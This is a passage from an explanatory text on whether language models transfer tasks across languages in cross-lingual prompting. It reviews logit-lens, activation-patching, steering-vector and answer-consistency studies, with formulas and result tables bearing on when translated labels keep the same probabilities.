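Cross-lingual prompting can work only if what a model infers from English demonstrations also applies to a Spanish query. The label-matching assumption also requires the translated labels to have the same rescaled probabilities as the source labels (the strong version), or at least the same most probable label (the weak version). A model could represent badness in the same way in both languages and still give "bueno" a much higher probability than "malo".

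In research on multilingual networks, "concept" usually means the meaning of one word, such as BOOK, in any language. Xie and colleagues use "latent concept" for something broader, which determines a whole task and its format. Shared word meanings would make it easier for a task to carry over between languages, but they aren't evidence that tasks do carry over.

### English in the middle layers

A Transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state, which every layer updates. After the last layer, an output step turns the final token's state into probabilities for the next token. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied this output step to states from the middle layers, a technique called the logit lens.

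The study used Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 per cent English. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked for the translation of "fleur" (flower). When prompts asked for Chinese, the next-word predictions read out from the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers were close to random. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English version of the answer was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

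Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers of Llama 2 hold an abstract meaning that lies closer to English words than to others, because English dominated the training text. Most of the state in these layers points in directions that barely affect the score of any token, so the state contains much more than an English word. They are therefore cautious about concluding that the model translates into English and then into Chinese.

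Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked whether the English signal comes from the model or from the method. They compared three ways of assigning a language to the same internal states:

- the logit lens, as Wendler and colleagues used it
- the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer so that the state better predicts the final output
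- a clustering method, which finds the language whose typical states the new state most resembles

On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods did. Those two methods favoured the language of the question. Throughout the training of two models, OLMo-2 and Apertus, the clustering method and a logit-lens method seldom picked the same leading language.

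Each method has a built-in bias. The tuned lens learns to reproduce the final output, so it may hide an intermediate step in English. The clusters come from states the model forms while reading text in each language, which favours the input language. The logit lens uses an output step trained only for the last layer. Bayazit and colleagues cannot determine which method is right, because nobody can observe a "latent language" directly.

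However, the English signal is not purely an artefact, because its size depends on the model as well as on the method. When they applied the same read-out to translation prompts in several models, English competed more strongly in Llama 2 than in Aya 23 and Apertus, which are more multilingual.

For a cross-lingual prompt, whether the model can use a state formed in one language when processing another matters more than which language the middle layers resemble. To test this, researchers have to change the state and see what the model does, because reading out the state cannot settle it.

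### Copying a meaning from one prompt into another

Activation patching does this by running a model on two prompts and copying an internal state from the first run into the second. If the output changes, the copied state contained the information responsible. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The first prompt asked for a translation of "book" from German into Italian, and the second asked for a translation of "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

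| Layer of the copied state | What the second prompt then produces |
| --- | --- |
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the copy |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

At layers 12 to 16, the copy changes the language of the answer but not its meaning. By then, the model has apparently determined the output language but not yet brought in the word to be translated.

Two explanations fit this result. The model may have one representation of BOOK for all languages, or it may have a German BOOK and a separate procedure for turning it into an Italian one. Dumas and colleagues told them apart by averaging. Suppose a state is the sum of a meaning part and a language part:

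state = meaning + language

If a model represents a word's meaning the same way in every language, averaging its states for "book" over several languages preserves the meaning and blends only the parts that represent the language. If the representation of the meaning differs between languages, the average should mix those versions into something the model cannot use.

They took prompts that translated "book" from five languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian), averaged the states at that word, and copied the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt in place of the state at "lemon". Llama 2 then produced the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when the copied state came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement. The researchers found the same benefit from averaging across languages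 in several other models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Aya 23.

This is good evidence that a model can use a meaning it takes from one language to produce output in another. It is weak evidence about label matching, because Dumas and colleagues added up the probabilities of all known translations. For "shop" in French, they would count "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" together. A label set allows only one of these words, and shared meanings do not determine how the probability divides among them. Even a model with perfectly shared meanings could produce the example in which "bueno" beat "malo" despite a 70 per cent belief that the review was bad.

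### How good the shared meanings are

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) applied the same test to 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM, a European model with 1.7 billion parameters, to find out when shared meanings form. The study used 398 nouns and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched the expected translation. From early in training, copying in an averaged meaning usually worked at least as well as asking the model to translate the word. Shared meanings therefore do not seem to form by gradually merging separate meanings for each language.

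Success depended more on the output language than on the input language. Copying the state helped translation into English the most, followed by Chinese and then Russian, which is also the order of their shares in the training text. This makes sense because the copied state lets the model skip much of the work of processing the input, but the model still has to turn the meaning into a word. If the same holds for classification, a low-resource language could hurt performance most at the last step, when the model produces the label. That would fit XGLM's results with Igbo labels, although Körner and colleagues did not test Igbo or XGLM.

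Native speakers also checked the answers, and some apparent improvements turned out to be changes in behaviour. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and copying shifted EuroLLM's answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". For Spanish "mañana", the answer changed from "morning" to "tomorrow", though both are correct. Averaging over languages removes a double meaning that exists in only one of them, so it favours the sense that the languages share. The model also translated the French word "tour" as "tower" instead of repeating it in English.

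The improvement that Dumas and colleagues found may therefore come partly from choosing the usual sense rather than from a cleaner representation of the meaning. This would not undermine their main result, since a muddled average could not have produced the right word. But it is a reason for caution with labels that have several senses, such as "bueno". A shared meaning may lead to the right sense in a translation prompt, where the format makes the task clear, but the other senses could still raise the word's probability after a review.

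For French and Spanish, copying gave more wrong answers than ordinary translation on the rarest words. All these experiments also used tasks on single nouns, which are much simpler than tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

### From word meanings to tasks

Evidence from function vectors is more directly relevant to the Bayesian account. A function vector is a list of numbers that researchers extract from a model's activity while it reads demonstrations of a task. Adding it to the model's activity on another prompt can make the model do that task without demonstrations. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) describes function vectors as "compact additive representations of tasks".

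In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), function vectors from examples in one language steered emotion detection in several others, with no demonstrations in those languages. This is the closest test of what cross-lingual prompting requires, because the vectors transfer information about a classification task rather than a word. The result does not show that this information is a posterior over tasks, and the paper does not test label matching, which would require comparing two sets of labels after the same query.

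Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, did the reverse and changed the language while leaving the task alone. They gave three models six English demonstrations followed by a question in another language. To compute a "language vector", they ran each model on matching text in English and in the target language, averaged the states over all tokens at one layer, and took the mean difference:

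v = average of (state for target-language text − state for English text)

They then used it for activation steering, adding it to the prompt's states at that layer with an adjustable strength. Adding it only to the English demonstrations worked best on average. In effect, this shifts the demonstrations towards the language of the question without translating them. They chose the layer, strength and position by searching on separate validation questions. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in per cent. MGSM and MSVAMP test school mathematics, and XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

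| Demonstrations | MGSM | XNLI | MSVAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 61.0 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| English, with a random vector | 62.4 | 63.4 | – |
| English, with the language vector | 65.9 | 64.3 | 68.6 |
| Target language | 68.2 | 65.0 | 70.1 |

The language vector closed more than half of the gap to demonstrations in the target language on all three tests. On MGSM it did about as well as having the model translate the demonstrations (66.1 per cent), which used an average of 324 extra tokens per question. Scores for single languages are less reliable, since their steps of 1.2 points imply only 84 questions per language. Over three repetitions with different demonstrations and vectors, the average gain on MGSM was 5.3 points (95 per cent interval 3.0 to 7.8).

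The evidence that the gain comes from language is weaker on XNLI, the only classification task, where a random vector produced two-thirds of Llama's gain. With Qwen2.5-7B, a random vector raised accuracy from 74.8 to 75.3 per cent, while the language vector raised it to 75.5. Searching over layers and strengths can apparently improve accuracy with a vector in almost any direction. On MGSM, a random vector of the same length as the language vector produced less than a third of the gain. A vector from the most similar other language reached 63.6 per cent, and one from the least similar reached 62.1, so the right language does matter on that task.

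### Are language and task separate variables?

If language and task were separate parts of the internal state, a language vector would work equally well whichever task it came from. The evidence from Qwen2.5-7B is mixed. Of the six transfers between three tests, three raised accuracy, one made no difference and two lowered it. Vectors from XNLI raised accuracy on MGSM from 73.6 to 77.0 per cent, slightly more than MGSM's own vectors did. But vectors from MSVAMP lowered accuracy on XNLI from 75.2 to 74.0 per cent, and vectors from MGSM left accuracy on MSVAMP unchanged at 75.2 per cent, even though both tests consist of mathematics problems.

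Another reason for doubt is that vectors from ordinary translated sentences lowered Llama's accuracy on XNLI, from 68.3 to 60.2 per cent in Greek and from 59.9 to 51.2 per cent in Thai. These should be the purest language vectors, because the sentences have no question-and-answer format. Vectors from XNLI's own examples raised accuracy in both languages, so they probably also carry something about the format of the examples.

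Language and task therefore seem to be partly separable. The Bayesian account can accommodate this because it has separate variables for task and language, and Bigelow and colleagues would describe adding a language vector as changing the prior on the language variable. But the experiments show only that shifting the model's state can help, not that the model keeps separate probabilities for the two variables.

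Even a perfect language vector might not improve label matching. If it made every Spanish word 20 times as likely, the rescaled shares of "malo" and "bueno" would not change.

### Biased answers or less certain ones

Comparing answers across languages tests label matching more directly. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked why models answer factual questions less accurately in some languages than in others. The cause could be bias, where the model favours a different answer in the target language, or variance, where it favours the same answer but gives it less consistently.

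They model variance as a flattening of the distribution. For two answers, this comes to

target odds = (source odds)^γ

where γ lies between 0 and 1. If a model gives "bad" 0.9 and "good" 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1. With γ = 0.5 they fall to 3 to 1 in the target language, so the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The weak version of label matching holds because the winner is the same, but the strong version fails.

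Repeated sampling can distinguish variance from bias, because taking a majority vote over many answers in each language raises agreement if the problem is variance and lowers it if the problem is bias. In this example, single answers in the two languages agree with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. With many samples, the majority answer in both languages is "bad" and agreement approaches 1. If the target language is instead biased, with probability 0.25 for "bad" and 0.75 for the other answer, single answers agree with probability 0.30 and majority votes over many samples almost never agree.

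Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used ECLeKTic, which tests facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and a version of the MMLU exam that mixes languages within a question. On both tests, answers in different languages became more alike as they combined more samples. They estimate that the error is unbiased for about 90 per cent of ECLeKTic examples and 95 per cent of MMLU ones.

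The ECLeKTic estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers turned its free-text answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared averages. The target average pooled all eleven other languages, so opposite biases in two languages could cancel out. Two distributions can also have the same average but different top answers. The MMLU estimate is more convincing for label matching because it compares the top answers to multiple-choice questions.

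In one of their own examples, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti was established (the answer is 1992). Its answers averaged 1991.7 under normal sampling, but when they made it always choose the most probable next token, it answered 1986 every time. This model reasons before it answers, so choosing the most probable token at each step need not lead to the most probable final answer. Still, the usual classification method relies on the top label, which can be wrong even when the average is correct.

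*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) gives reason to think that some bias remains. Qwen-2.5 7B answered each MGSM problem 32 times in every language. Its answers were more consistent within a language than across languages, even after training that greatly improved both. Variance alone should not produce this gap. Suppose the model's most common answer is the same in English and Swahili, but it gives that answer 90 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent in Swahili. Consistency within a language then averages 75 per cent. Across languages, the most common English answer appears in 60 per cent of the Swahili answers and the most common Swahili answer in 90 per cent of the English ones, which also averages 75 per cent. A gap larger than sampling noise therefore means that the model's most common answer sometimes differs between languages.

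### Why flattening still matters for labels

Piratla and colleagues treated different wordings of an answer as the same answer, so their test concerns meanings and leaves out the problem of choosing a label word. For two labels, flattening and wording fit into one equation:

log(target odds) = γ × log(source odds) + b

Here b is the advantage the wording gives to one target label, assuming the source labels have no such advantage. The strong version requires γ = 1 and b = 0. The weak version requires only b = 0, because flattening alone never changes which label is most probable. Calibrating as Zhao and colleagues do removes b but leaves γ unchanged.

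Flattening makes any wording advantage more harmful. In the earlier example, "bueno" was four times as easy to write as "malo", so the model answered "malo" only if the odds of a bad review were above 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. With γ = 0.5, the square root of the odds has to exceed 4, so the odds must be above 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. A model that is only less certain in Spanish would therefore mislabel more of the bad reviews, even though flattening by itself doesn't change which label is more probable for any review.

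If the error is mostly variance, giving the model several versions of the same question should help. Piratla and colleagues added five translations of each question to the prompt. GPT-5 was then right in both the source and the target language in 54.8 per cent of cases, up from 50.9, and DeepSeek in 35.7 per cent, up from 23.7. The translations came from the dataset, so users would first need a good translation system.

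Leaving the names in a translated question in their original language closed 60 to 70 per cent of the gap between languages for Gemini 2.0 models on ECLeKTic, so names seem to cause much of that gap. Sentiment labels are ordinary words, so the cause may be different for them. Piratla and colleagues also limit their conclusion to languages well represented in the training text, which excludes many of the languages for which users would most want English demonstrations.

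### Training a model to give matching answers

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define agreement between whole distributions. Take an English prompt and look at the model's distribution over English answers. Then translate the prompt into Spanish, let the model answer in Spanish, and translate the answer back. This round trip gives a second distribution over English answers:

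round trip(answer) = Σ p(answer | Spanish answer) × p(Spanish answer | Spanish prompt) × p(Spanish prompt | English prompt)

The sum runs over all Spanish prompts and answers. The model is consistent on this prompt if the divergence between the two distributions is at most a chosen limit ε. Translation tends to flatten a distribution, so one may raise the round-trip probabilities to any positive power and rescale them before the comparison.

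This definition differs from label matching in two ways. It translates the query as well as the labels, so a model can also fail by misunderstanding one of the two texts. It also adds up the probabilities of "malo", "mala" and "negativo" if they all translate back to "bad", so synonyms no longer compete with each other. Label matching doesn't count the probability of "negativo" when the chosen label is "malo".

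Because the power can be chosen freely, the definition falls between the weak and strong versions. With two labels, squaring and rescaling (0.75, 0.25) gives (0.9, 0.1), so these two distributions count as a perfect match. If both distributions have a clear winner, perfect consistency on two labels means only that the winner is the same. With three labels, the definition is stricter. No positive power turns (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) into (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), although both have the same winner.

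To train for consistency, Liu and colleagues reward answers that are probable on the round trip and penalise drift from the original model. If translation is one-to-one, the best solution multiplies the original distributions of the two languages:

new English(answer) ∝ English(answer) × Spanish(answer)^β₁

new Spanish(answer) ∝ Spanish(answer) × English(answer)^β₂

Suppose the model gives "bad" a probability of 0.9 after an English review, but gives "malo" only 0.4 after the review's Spanish translation. The weights β₁ and β₂ control how far each language's answer distribution moves towards the other's. Liu and colleagues prove that the result is perfectly consistent, by their definition, if β₁ × β₂ = 1.

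| Weights | "bad" | "malo" | Same winner | Same probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.40 | No | No |
| β₁ = 1, β₂ = 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| β₁ = 0.1, β₂ = 10 | 0.90 | Almost 1 | Yes | No |

Equal weights produce matching probabilities. The unequal weights protect the English answers, but they also raise the English odds to the tenth power before applying them to Spanish, which makes the Spanish answer far too confident. Someone who sends uncertain predictions to a human reviewer would then send hardly any. In practice, training may stop well before reaching this solution.

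Computing the reward during training would require the model to keep generating new answers, so Liu and colleagues fit the model's scores directly to the ideal solution on translated pairs of prompts. Their method, called direct consistency optimization, needs no correct answers. They tested it on nine models with 3 to 14 billion weights and 26 languages. The table covers the largest model of each family, trained on English and one other language at a time.

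| Test | Form of the answer | Consistency before (out of 100) | Gain | Gain in non-English accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMLU, general knowledge | Letter, four options | 60.9–76.1 | 4.8–12.6 | 0.5–8.5 |
| XCSQA, common sense | Letter, five options | 58.3–64.6 | 4.6–9.1 | 1.3–4.7 |
| BMLAMA, facts | A word, such as "Rome" | 38.9–42.2 | 12.3–16.7 | 12.2–17.6 |

Consistency was lowest on tests where the model had to choose among translated words. We would expect this from the wording problem, although the tests also differ in their questions and number of options. Training only on high-school microeconomics also raised consistency in other subjects by about 11 points, so the models did not just memorise matching answers.

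These scores measure only whether the model ranks the candidate answers in the same order in both languages. Liu and colleagues did not compute the divergence in their definition because it requires summing over every possible text. With a fixed list of candidates, they could easily have compared the rescaled probabilities. The results are therefore evidence that training can bring models closer to the weak version, but they do not test the strong version.

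Agreement also does not imply accuracy. For English and Swahili, the researchers tried weights meant to protect the Swahili answers and change the English ones, but training still changed 45 per cent of the Swahili answers, compared with 34 per cent of the English ones. Consistency rose from 49.4 to 59.5, the highest of the three settings, but English accuracy fell by 11.7 points and Swahili accuracy hardly changed. Weights meant to protect English instead gave a consistency of 56.6 and raised Swahili accuracy by 4.2 points without lowering English accuracy.

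Multiplying a model's answer distributions from two languages usually improves accuracy because its wrong answers tend to be less certain. On MMMLU, the average entropy of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, was 0.41 for correct answers and 0.98 for wrong ones. The flatter distribution has less influence on the product, so the combined answer tends to match the one from the language in which the model is correct. Piratla and colleagues likewise found that answers in the weaker language are mostly less certain, and seldom both confident and different from those in the stronger language.

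Liu and colleagues warn that forcing agreement could erase real cultural differences when the right answer depends on the language of the question. Sentiment labels may have the same problem. If Spanish reviewers use "bueno" for products that English reviewers would call acceptable, the two label sets should have different probabilities, and a model that satisfied the strong version would be wrong about one of the languages.
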